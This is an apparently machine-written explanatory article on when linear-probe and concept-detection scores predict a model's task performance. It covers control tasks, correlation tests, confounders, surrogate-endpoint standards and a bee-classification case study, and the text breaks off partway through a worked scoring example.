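# When probe and concept-detection scores predict a model's task performance

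## Probes, concept detectors and the task results they stand in for

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Its score is easy to get, and people often also use it to predict how well the network will do some task. For example, if a probe can detect the colour of a bee's head from the network's activations, people might expect the network to be good at telling bees apart, which is sometimes true. A score used this way is a proxy metric, and the result it stands in for, such as accuracy after further training, is the target.

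### Hidden states and probes

A deep network computes in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called a hidden state. A language model has one at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses $h_\ell(x)$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the text $x$. The model scores every possible next token by computing $W_U h_L(x) + b$, where $h_L(x)$ is the last hidden state, $W_U$ is the output matrix and $b$ is a bias vector. An image classifier works similarly but scores classes instead of tokens.

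Engineers often split a neural network into a backbone, the pretrained part that produces the features, and heads, the small task-specific classifiers trained on top of it. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) trained five heads on each of twelve vision backbones. One head names the kind of bee in a photograph. The other four are linear probes, each trained to detect a single concept, such as pollen on the hind legs.

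Building a probe takes four steps. Researchers freeze the model, so that nothing they do afterwards can change it. They run labelled examples through it and store the hidden state $h$ for each, along with a label saying whether the property is present. Then they fit a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest (the sigmoid squeezes any number into that range). Finally they score the probe on examples that it did not see in training. For more than two classes a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, replaces the sigmoid.

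Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. On ResNet-50, a thousand-class image classifier, their probes' error fell from 0.94 at the first layer they probed to 0.31 at the last. The low error at the last layer is unsurprising because the probe there has the same form as the model's own output layer and does the same job. Its error is therefore nearly the same as the model's task error, but the two diverge when a probe is trained to predict some other property or is applied elsewhere in the model.

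The same paper reports that probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits brought the error down from 8% to 2%, because even random layers transform the image in ways that help a linear classifier. A probe can therefore score 98% on a network whose own answers are still guesses.

Accuracy is the usual score, but it depends on how common the property is. If one photograph in ten shows pollen, a detector that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the property is. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so the detector that always answers "no" gets 0.5, which is chance. However, AUROC ignores the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no answers. A probe can rank examples almost perfectly and still give wrong answers because its threshold is off, which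 matters when the task uses those answers.

### Control tasks: did the probe do the learning?

A probe has its own parameters, and with enough of them it can learn a property that the hidden states hardly express. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of part-of-speech tagging, where a probe might learn to tag the vector for "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, without using any syntactic information from the model.

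*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking probes against a control task. Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags in use, relabelled the corpus with these tags, and trained the same kind of probe on the result. Because the tags are random, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

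A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model that other systems used for its word representations, got 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it predicted the random tags nearly as well. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units kept accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6.

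Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher probe accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. Anyone using probe accuracy to choose a layer therefore has to decide which ranking to trust.

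A control has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that giving each word a random tag is a suitable control for properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler control, shuffling the labels across the dataset, retraining the probe ten times and averaging the results.

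Researchers have since adapted the idea to current models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when they are patched into another run (copied over its states). States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. At the paper's main layers, all 50 probes still beat this control, with a mean AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

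Low selectivity is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a representation lacks the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The researchers traced the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Presumably it can, because a hidden state that makes word identity easy to read makes any word-by-word labelling easier, even a random one.

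### What concept accuracy averages over

When there are many concepts, researchers usually summarize the probes' results in one number. Concept accuracy is the share of examples that a detector correctly classifies as containing its concept or not, averaged over concepts. Mirhaji and colleagues use the unweighted mean, so each concept counts equally regardless of how many test images it has.

Their bee data show how much can disappear in that mean. The target was rule accuracy, the share of photographs for which their system picked the right expert-written rule (for bumble bees: fuzzy body, no dense hair on the hind legs). Two backbones had the same concept accuracy and very different rule accuracy:

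| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (MAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy body | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| Dense hair on hind legs | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| Pollen on hind legs | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Green head and thorax | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Mean over concepts | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Rule accuracy | 87.8 | 66.2 |

Dense hair appears in all three bee rules and pollen in only one, so a point of accuracy on hair probably matters more than a point on pollen, and ResNet-50's lead is on hair. This can't be the whole explanation, because the system also uses the bee classifier's label, and ResNet-50's classifier was better too (91.2% against 81.5%). In the same researchers' synthetic benchmark, 4 of the 16 concepts appear in no rule, so a quarter of the average concept score has no direct bearing on the task.

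The mean also doesn't show whether the detectors make mistakes on the same images. Suppose four detectors are each right on 90 of the same 100 photographs. If they all fail on the same ten, 90 photographs have all four concepts right. If each fails on a different ten, only 60 do. Mean concept accuracy is 90% in both cases, but results on a task that needs several concepts at once could be very different. Mirhaji and colleagues tested each concept on its own set of images, so their concept scores don't show how often mistakes coincide.

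### Task performance, and how much a proxy can claim

"Task performance" can refer to several measurements, some closer to what a probe measures than others. The closest is the accuracy of a task head on frozen features, because the head and the probe take the same vectors as input. Fine-tuned accuracy is less close because fine-tuning updates the model's weights, which may change the hidden states that the probe measured. Prompted accuracy involves no training, but the model has to produce the answer through its own output, which the probe bypasses. Sometimes the target is the success of an intervention, such as whether adding a probe's direction to the hidden states changes the model's output in the intended way.

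A proxy is useful mostly because it is cheaper and faster to obtain than the task result. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), a paper on statistical method, starts from the general problem that the outcome of interest is often expensive or slow to obtain. Fine-tuning a large model on twenty tasks is both. A linear probe on a hidden state of 768 numbers has only 769 parameters to fit, and one pass through the data yields hidden states for any number of probes. Speed matters most during training, when a team wants to know whether to continue training a model. When a task score shows that a model fails, probes at every layer may also show where the needed information goes missing.

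The uses of a proxy depend on the claim made for it. The weakest claim is association, which means that among models already measured on both, those with high probe scores also tend to have high task scores. Researchers usually report the strength of this association as a correlation coefficient.

Prediction also requires the relation to hold for a model or dataset that wasn't used to establish it. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) provides a modest test of this. The researchers trained probes on one checkpoint (a saved stage of a language model's training) to predict downstream results, then applied them to later checkpoints. On one benchmark, a probe from checkpoint 200 scored 0.930 on that checkpoint and 0.867 on checkpoint 1,200. It held up fairly well, though checkpoints from one training run are closely related, so a different model would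 be a harder test.

The strongest claim is that the proxy can replace the target, so that decisions based on the proxy will turn out well without anyone measuring the target. Medicine has long used such proxies, called surrogate endpoints, often with bad results. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) gives the example of flecainide and encainide, two heart drugs that reduced minor arrhythmias but increased deaths. This can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly associated. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even if the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome. A laboratory that trains a model to raise its probe score faces much the same problem, because the old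 correlation between score and task performance may not hold once the laboratory changes the score instead of only observing it.

*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) offers a more direct measure, surrogate regret, which is the expected loss in the real outcome from following the rule that looks best on the surrogate. The measure also applies easily to choosing between models. In an invented example, two language models, A and B, have to complete sentences like "The keys to the cabinet ..." with "is" or "are", and a probe reads from their hidden states whether the subject is plural. The probe is 98% accurate on A and 91% on B, but A picks the right verb 80% of the time and B 93%. Choosing the model with the higher probe score would therefore mean choosing A, with a surrogate regret of 13 percentage points in verb accuracy.

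A proxy may also be accurate but unnecessary. In psychometrics, a new measure has to improve on the predictions of existing ones. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies this test to scores for the working process of AI agents. It is fair to apply it to probes too, since there isn't much reason to train them if parameter count predicts the task score just as well.

### Decodable and used

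Model A may have the better probe score and the worse grammar because its hidden states mark the plural subject very clearly, but its later layers follow the nearest noun, "cabinet", instead. In model B, the mark may be fainter, but the later layers use it. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from a hidden state, but training a probe doesn't test whether the model uses that information. Belinkov attributes this problem to training the model and the probe separately, which means the probe is scored without reference to the model's own task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, even recovered properties that a model didn't need for its training task.

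To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden state and observe the output. Belinkov's review reports two such experiments on language models, with opposite conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted hidden states in the direction favoured by a probe for singular and plural, and the model got better at sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and deleted the direction each one found, until little of the property was left. Removing a property that probes had detected accurately did not reliably make the model much worse at language modelling. Probes therefore sometimes find information the model uses, but their accuracy is a poor guide to whether they have.

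More recent work mostly supports Elazar and colleagues. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on balanced brackets, where each bracket's nesting depth can be computed exactly. Probes read that depth well, even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the direction of a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The model therefore used part of what the probe read, but a feature's weight in the probe was barely correlated with its influence on the model (rank correlation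 0.10).

Interventions are harder to run than probes, and their results can be inconclusive. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers pushed a model's hidden states along the direction given by their probe, but the set-up failed a check they had fixed in advance, so they drew no causal conclusion.

Probes can also find little information in tokens that affect a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers (image models that process a picture as a set of patches, or tokens) trained to count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens that covered the objects changed the prediction, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

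## How a correlation between a probe score and task performance is tested

To test whether a probe score tracks task performance, researchers collect a probe score and a task score for each thing they compare. They calculate the correlation coefficient between the two scores, then check whether it could have arisen without a real link between them.

### What each point stands for

Each pair of probe score and task performance can represent a model, a layer, a checkpoint, a task or a single question. A probe score can predict performance well across one of these units and badly across another, so researchers have to choose the unit that matches the decision they want to make.

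| Each point is | A high correlation means that | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| A question | the model tends to be right where the probe score is high | spotting likely errors |
| A layer | layers with higher probe scores give better task results | choosing a layer |
| A checkpoint | both scores rise and fall together during training | deciding whether to keep training |
| A model | models with higher probe scores do the task better | choosing a model |
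| A task | the model does better on tasks with higher probe scores | choosing tasks for a model |

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* uses probes to predict whether a checkpoint will answer each question correctly. The paper's own probe design had an average AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe and 0.580 for an estimate based on training loss. AUROC here measures how well each method separates the questions a checkpoint answers correctly from those it doesn't, so a probe with a high score could still be useless for telling which of two models is better.

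Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn that an association can change direction between a population and its subgroups, or between a subgroup and its individual members. The correlation across checkpoints of one model could likewise differ from the correlation across models. Within one training run, probe scores and task scores may both rise because training continues, which would produce a high correlation across checkpoints even if the two scores were unrelated across finished models.

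### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose there are $n$ models, and model $i$ has probe score $x_i$ and task score $y_i$. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ as the averages, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator is positive when models with above-average probe scores tend to have above-average task scores. The denominator scales $r$ to between -1 and 1, and $r$ reaches those limits only if the points form a straight line.

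Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, it has a shorter formula, which *MyoMiner*, a paper on gene activity in muscle, gives as

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely. For example, five invented models might have probe scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 90 and task scores of 53, 52, 51, 50 and 80. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, almost entirely because the fifth model scores far higher on both. The Spearman correlation is 0 because the other four models rank in the opposite order on the two scores. If task accuracy instead rises only slightly until the probe score passes 80 and then rises sharply, the Spearman correlation can be 1 while the Pearson correlation is well below 1.

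A third coefficient is Kendall's $\tau$, which *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines as the number of model pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.6 means that the two scores put 80% of pairs in the same order. A weighted version counts pairs that include one of the best models more heavily.

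Weighted Kendall is the usual choice in research on transferability metrics. These scores are calculated from a pretrained model's features, or its predictions on the new data, to forecast its accuracy after fine-tuning. They are closely related to probes, and researchers have examined the methods for testing them unusually thoroughly. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) note in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* that a metric with a low Pearson correlation isn't necessarily bad, since it may still rank the models correctly. Plain Kendall's drawback is that it gives the order of the two worst models as much weight as the order of the two best, though hardly anyone needs to know which model is worst.

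### How little a dozen models can settle

A correlation over twelve models is an estimate, and usually a rough one. The standard way to put an interval around it starts with Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \mathrm{arctanh}(r)$$

As *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains, $z$ is approximately normal with variance $1/(n-3)$. The 95% interval for the correlation is therefore

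$$\tanh\left(\mathrm{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* uses the same interval for Spearman correlations.

For a correlation of 0.64 over 12 models, $z$ is 0.758 and its standard error is 1/3. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.105 to 1.411, which converts back to correlations of about 0.10 and 0.89, so the probe could be anywhere from nearly worthless to very good for comparing models. With 48 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.43 to 0.78. With 12 models, any positive correlation below about 0.57 has an interval that includes zero.

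Twelve models is not an unusually small sample for this kind of work. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and uses fifteen. With fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 if the true correlation is near zero. The paper describes fifteen models as enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but they are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

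Fisher's formula also assumes that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, and outliers can make its interval too narrow. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a correlation of 0.49 over 17 points, for which the formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.79. The bootstrap, which redraws the points many times with replacement and recalculates the correlation each time, gives a wider interval of -0.19 to 0.87 because the data contain outliers.

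A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the data. Researchers shuffle the task scores among the models thousands of times and count how often the shuffled scores give a correlation as high as the original. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict the effects of changes in companies, compares twelve models' benchmark scores with their scores on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, and 10,000 shuffles gave a p-value of 0.0002. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the correlation is less certain, since leaving out two of the real changes, both at US banks, lowered it to 0.73.

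Comparing two proxies takes even more data. Suppose one probe's score correlates with task performance at 0.64 across twelve models, and another's at 0.50. The first correlation is statistically significant and the second isn't, but this doesn't show that the first probe is better. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this inference as a mistake and recommends testing the difference between the correlations directly.

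### Points that aren't independent

If the question is about models, the number of models determines how much the data can show. Testing twelve models in four settings each produces 48 points, but there are still only twelve models. Putting $n = 48$ into Fisher's formula gives a narrow interval of 0.43 to 0.78, a mistake that *Ten common statistical mistakes* calls inflating the units of analysis.

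One remedy is to average each model's results across its settings before calculating the correlation, though *Repeated Measures Correlation* warns that this can also give misleading results. Another is a cluster bootstrap. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small language-model agents, scores several items from each task. Because these items share a goal and a system prompt, its bootstrap resamples whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's items together. For a correlation across models, researchers would resample whole models with all their settings.

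Different models may not be independent either, because laboratories release them in families that share data and design. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) tests eight models but counts them as roughly five training lineages. There is no exact way to count lineages, but a low count can greatly widen the interval. If twelve models held only as much information as five independent ones, the interval around 0.64 would run from about -0.56 to 0.97.

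### Ceilings and narrow ranges

Suppose a probe scores 80, 90, 99, 99 and 99 on five models whose task scores are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.88, even though the probe has hit its ceiling and can't separate the best three models, which are probably the ones someone would want to choose between. A ceiling on the task causes a similar problem. If every model scores 98% on a benchmark, there is almost no variation for a probe to predict. Researchers can often fix this by making the probe's test or the task harder.

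Choosing similar models also lowers the correlation, even if no score is near its limit. If the relation is linear with equal scatter throughout, and the chosen models' probe scores spread $u$ times as widely as those of all models, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 across all models would fall to about 0.57 among models with a third of the spread. Selection researchers have long known about this effect because they can follow up only the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* says that Cyril Burt, more than half a century earlier, criticised people for judging an entrance exam by how well it ranked those who had passed.

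A low correlation among similar models therefore doesn't show that a probe is useless over a wider range. But the practical problem is often choosing between similar models, and a high correlation over a wide range doesn't help much with that. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models trained on genomes, compared the scores of linear and nonlinear probes. Over all 143 combinations of 11 models and 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.964. Within individual tasks, it was strongly positive on twelve and negative on the thirteenth, where the models' scores were so close together that their order was mostly noise.

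### Model size as a confounder

Larger models tend to have better probe scores and better task scores. The two can therefore correlate even if the probe adds nothing to what the parameter count already shows. Partial correlation adjusts for this. With size as $z$,

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

*Partial correlation analysis indicates causal relationships*, a genetics paper, also describes partial correlation as a correlation between residuals, the errors left after a prediction. Researchers fit one straight line to predict the probe score from model size and another to predict the task score from it, then correlate the two sets of errors.

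Suppose probe score and task performance correlate at 0.64. If each also correlates with model size at 0.8, the partial correlation controlling for size is exactly 0, so the probe has no linear relation to performance beyond what size explains. If each correlates with size at 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.44. With twelve models, its 95% interval runs from about -0.22 to 0.82, using $n-4$ instead of $n-3$ in the standard error because of the control variable. Twelve models are therefore usually too few to show that a probe adds to what size predicts.

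A probe may still be measuring something relevant when the partial correlation is zero. Larger models may do the task better because their hidden states represent the concept more clearly, in which case adjusting for size removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. The adjustment is most useful for deciding whether a probe is worth training. When each data point is a layer, depth can be the confounder, and studies of steering (adding a direction to hidden states to change a model's output) have to correct for it.

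The result can depend on how researchers control for other variables. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tests whether a stability score for representations correlates with how much probe accuracy varies, and controls for average probe accuracy in two ways. On a dataset of flower photographs, dividing the variation by average accuracy gave a correlation of +0.384, but a partial correlation gave -0.073, which was not significant.

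When each point is a task, the number of classes can be a confounder, because choosing among a hundred classes is harder than choosing among five. Agostinelli and colleagues took one model, ResNet-50, and made 100 smaller tasks from each of four image datasets by drawing between 2% and 100% of the classes. They then tested how well several transferability metrics ranked these tasks by fine-tuned accuracy, and included a baseline that used only the number of classes. This baseline had an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.866, close to the best metric's 0.898. LogME, a metric that estimates how probable the labels are given the model's features, got -0.781. When every task had half of its dataset's classes, LogME rose to 0.462 and the best metric fell to 0.543. The first test apparently measured mostly how sensitive the metrics were to the number of classes.

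*Newer is not always better* (2021) suggests comparing tasks with different numbers of classes by their gain relative to random guessing, $(\text{accuracy}-1/C)/(1/C)$ for $C$ equally common classes. By this measure, 50% accuracy on ten classes (a gain of 4) is better than 60% on five (a gain of 2).

### Pooling datasets can reverse the result

Suppose researchers test three models on each of two datasets and get these scores:

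| | Probe score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, model 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Dataset A, model 2 | 65 | 48 |
| Dataset A, model 3 | 70 | 46 |
| Dataset B, model 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Dataset B, model 2 | 85 | 78 |
| Dataset B, model 3 | 90 | 76 |

On each dataset the correlation is -1, so the model with the best probe score is the worst at the task. But if the researchers pool all six points, the Pearson correlation is about 0.88, because models score higher on both the probe and the task on dataset B. The pooled Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, is still positive at 0.54. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, which Kievit and colleagues describe.

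Pooling can also create a correlation where there is none. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* simulated two variables that were uncorrelated within every group, with groups that differed only in their averages. The pooled correlations ranged from -0.56 to 0.48. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* warns that merging datasets can also hide a real correlation.

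The simplest safeguard is to calculate and report the correlation for every dataset. Researchers who need a single number can subtract each dataset's average from its scores before pooling, which gives a correlation of -1 in the example.

Results from different experiments often disagree. Agostinelli and colleagues ran 715,000 variations of their experiments, changing the target dataset, the pool of models or the measure of success, and checked whether each change altered the ranking of the transferability metrics. When only the dataset changed, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation with each other of 0.23 in image segmentation (labelling every pixel) and 0.62 in image classification. A metric that ranks first on one dataset may therefore rank lower on another.

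### Noise lowers a correlation

Probe scores vary with the training examples and the random seed, and task scores vary with the test questions. This noise usually makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's attenuation formula,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that isn't noise. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, researchers should expect to observe about 0.67.

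Researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results, as *Accounting for Experimental Noise* does with repeated measurements of yeast. For probes, they can train a second set on different examples with a new seed. Many studies skip this step. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) notes that earlier work often simulated small datasets by drawing a subset of a larger one with a single random seed, which can't show how much the scores would change with another draw. Researchers have also checked for this kind of noise in quality scores for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions.

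Task scores can be just as unreliable. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain recordings, ranks ten models on 22 tasks. Rankings from random sets of five tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, with a 95% range of 0.67 to 0.99. These correlations are probably inflated, since the five tasks also count towards the full ranking. Even with all 22 tasks, only 15 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, so a proxy that orders some of the other pairs differently from the benchmark may not be wrong.

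Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation. At the same reliabilities, an observed 0.64 becomes 0.86. The corrected value helps to decide whether two properties are related, but the uncorrected value is more relevant to someone choosing a model, because they will use the noisy probe to choose. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If the probe and the task use the same test images, an unusually easy sample can raise both scores and make the observed correlation too high.

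### Can the proxy replace the task?

Medicine has stricter standards for replacing an outcome with a proxy, or surrogate. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, validation should show that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A correlation between probe scores and task scores across existing models is like the first kind of evidence. To get the second kind, researchers would change how models are trained in several ways and test whether the changes that raise the probe score most also raise the task score most.

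*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a lung cancer study, accepted a surrogate only if both correlations were close to 1. It rated a squared correlation above 0.9 as excellent and one between 0.25 and 0.5 as moderate. A correlation of 0.64 would be moderate on this scale, because its square is 0.41.

For models, a direct test is to predict the task scores of models that played no part in fitting the relation. Researchers fit a line from probe score to task score on some models, apply it to the others and measure the errors. A common summary is

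$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted task score. An $R^2$ of 0 means that the predictions are no better than giving every model the average score, and on new models it can be negative. Even without the extra difficulty of new models, a correlation of 0.64 makes the typical error only 23% smaller than always guessing the average. At 0.9 it is 56% smaller.

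*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which looks for small sets of benchmarks that predict the rest, shows how to organise such a test. The researchers split the models at random into ten groups, predicted the scores in one group from the other nine, and repeated the process with five different splits. They also checked whether the chosen benchmarks still predicted the rest for models released later. This is closer to real use, because a random split can put closely related models in both the predicted group and the other nine. Holding out whole families of models would help for the same reason.

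The average is a weak baseline, and model size is often a much stronger one. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined a standard test of transferability metrics with eleven image models. Singh and colleagues ranked the models once, mostly by size, and used that ranking for all six datasets without looking at any features. Its average weighted Kendall correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.91, against 0.57 for LogME, the best of the transferability metrics. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers already knew which models usually performed best, but a metric that uses the data should still do better than a fixed ranking. When they kept only the smallest model from each family, leaving seven models, every metric's correlation fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets.

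*RehearsalBench* passed a similar check. Its ranking put pairs of models in the right order more often than ranking by price (67% of pairs) or a popular leaderboard based on users' votes (60%).

A proxy that ranks models well overall can still rank the wrong one first. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found benchmarks with correlations of 0.8 or more with the target, but also checked how many models the benchmark and target rankings shared in their top five and top ten.

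Selection loss, or surrogate regret, measures a bad pick most directly. It is the performance lost by choosing the model with the highest proxy score instead of the best model. Agostinelli and colleagues instead divide the chosen model's accuracy by the best model's. In their image-classification experiments, the metric NLEEP had the highest Pearson correlation 93% of the time. But when metrics were ranked by the accuracy of the model they chose, NLEEP came first in only 30% of experiments and LogME in 53%. LogME was therefore the better metric for choosing a single model in these experiments, even though its correlation was usually lower.

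Selection loss also needs a baseline. If every model's accuracy is between 90% and 91%, even the worst choice loses at most one point, so a small loss isn't evidence that the proxy is useful. Researchers can compare the proxy's loss with the average loss from a random choice, which is the best score minus the average score, and with the loss from choosing the largest model.

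## Concept accuracy and rule accuracy across twelve vision backbones

In the bee study by Mirhaji and colleagues, concept detectors feed directly into the task, so concept accuracy should predict task performance here if it does anywhere. Their system, FLUENT, uses a classifier's predicted class and the yes-or-no outputs of linear concept detectors to search for the expert-written rule that best explains an image. Concept accuracy mostly predicts task performance on synthetic images. On bee photographs the correlation is also high, but the classifier's own accuracy predicts the results better, and some backbones do much better or worse than their concept accuracy suggests.

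### The two datasets

The synthetic images belong to three invented classes (Kallow, Vumble and Dadron) and contain up to 16 invented concepts, each a distinct visual pattern. A program placed the patterns at random positions and sizes on a tiled background and recorded which ones it had used, so the true concepts are known exactly. Each class has two rules, and every image satisfies exactly one of the six. One of the Kallow rules is

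> (Alorn or Vornex) and (Krad or Zandool), and no Guffit, Smeek, Hebda or Wexil.

All six rules have this form, with two either-or conditions and four concepts that must be absent. Knowing the class therefore narrows the possible rules to two, which can be told apart only by the concepts.

The bee photographs show six species in three groups, with one rule per group. Bumble bees have a fuzzy body but no dense hair on the hind legs, while hairy leg bees have both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. Green metallic sweat bees have a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, but neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair. Because each group has only one rule, a system that identifies the group correctly could select the right rule without detecting any concepts.

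Another weakness of the bee data is that nobody is known to have checked which concepts are visible in each test photograph. Mirhaji and colleagues gave all photographs in a group the same concepts, so every green sweat bee counts as carrying pollen even if its photograph shows none. If a detector correctly finds no pollen in such a photograph, the system is less likely to pick the rule that counts as right.

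### How FLUENT scores a rule

FLUENT starts with the predicted class $\hat{\ell}$ and an answer $\hat{c}_i$ from each concept detector. It then gives each rule $r$ the score

$$w(r) = P(\hat{\ell} \mid \ell_r)\sum_{c \text{ satisfying } r}\ \prod_{i \text{ in } r} P(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

The first factor is how often the classifier predicts $\hat{\ell}$ for images of the rule's class, $\ell_r$. The sum covers every combination $c$ of true concept states (present or absent) that would satisfy the rule. For each concept the rule mentions, FLUENT multiplies how often the detector gives the answer it gave when the concept is in that state by how common that state is. The detectors' error rates come from their test sets. FLUENT then divides each rule's score by the total for all rules to get what the paper calls the rule's confidence, and picks the rule with the highest confidence.

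As an example with invented error rates, suppose the classifier recognises each group of bees 90% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two groups. Suppose also that every detector is right 90% of the time, two thirds of bees have fuzzy bodies, and one third have each of the other three concepts, which is close to the paper's estimates. The classifier correctly labels a photograph as a bumble bee, and the fuzzy-body detector is correctly positive, but the dense-hair detector is wrongly positive. The other two detectors are negative.

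| Rule | Class factor | Fuzzy-body factor | Dense-hair factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumble bee | 0.90 | 0.9 × 2/3 | 0.1 × 2/3 | 0.036 |
| Hairy leg bee | 0.05 | 0.9 × 2/3 | 0.9 × 1/3 | 0.009 |

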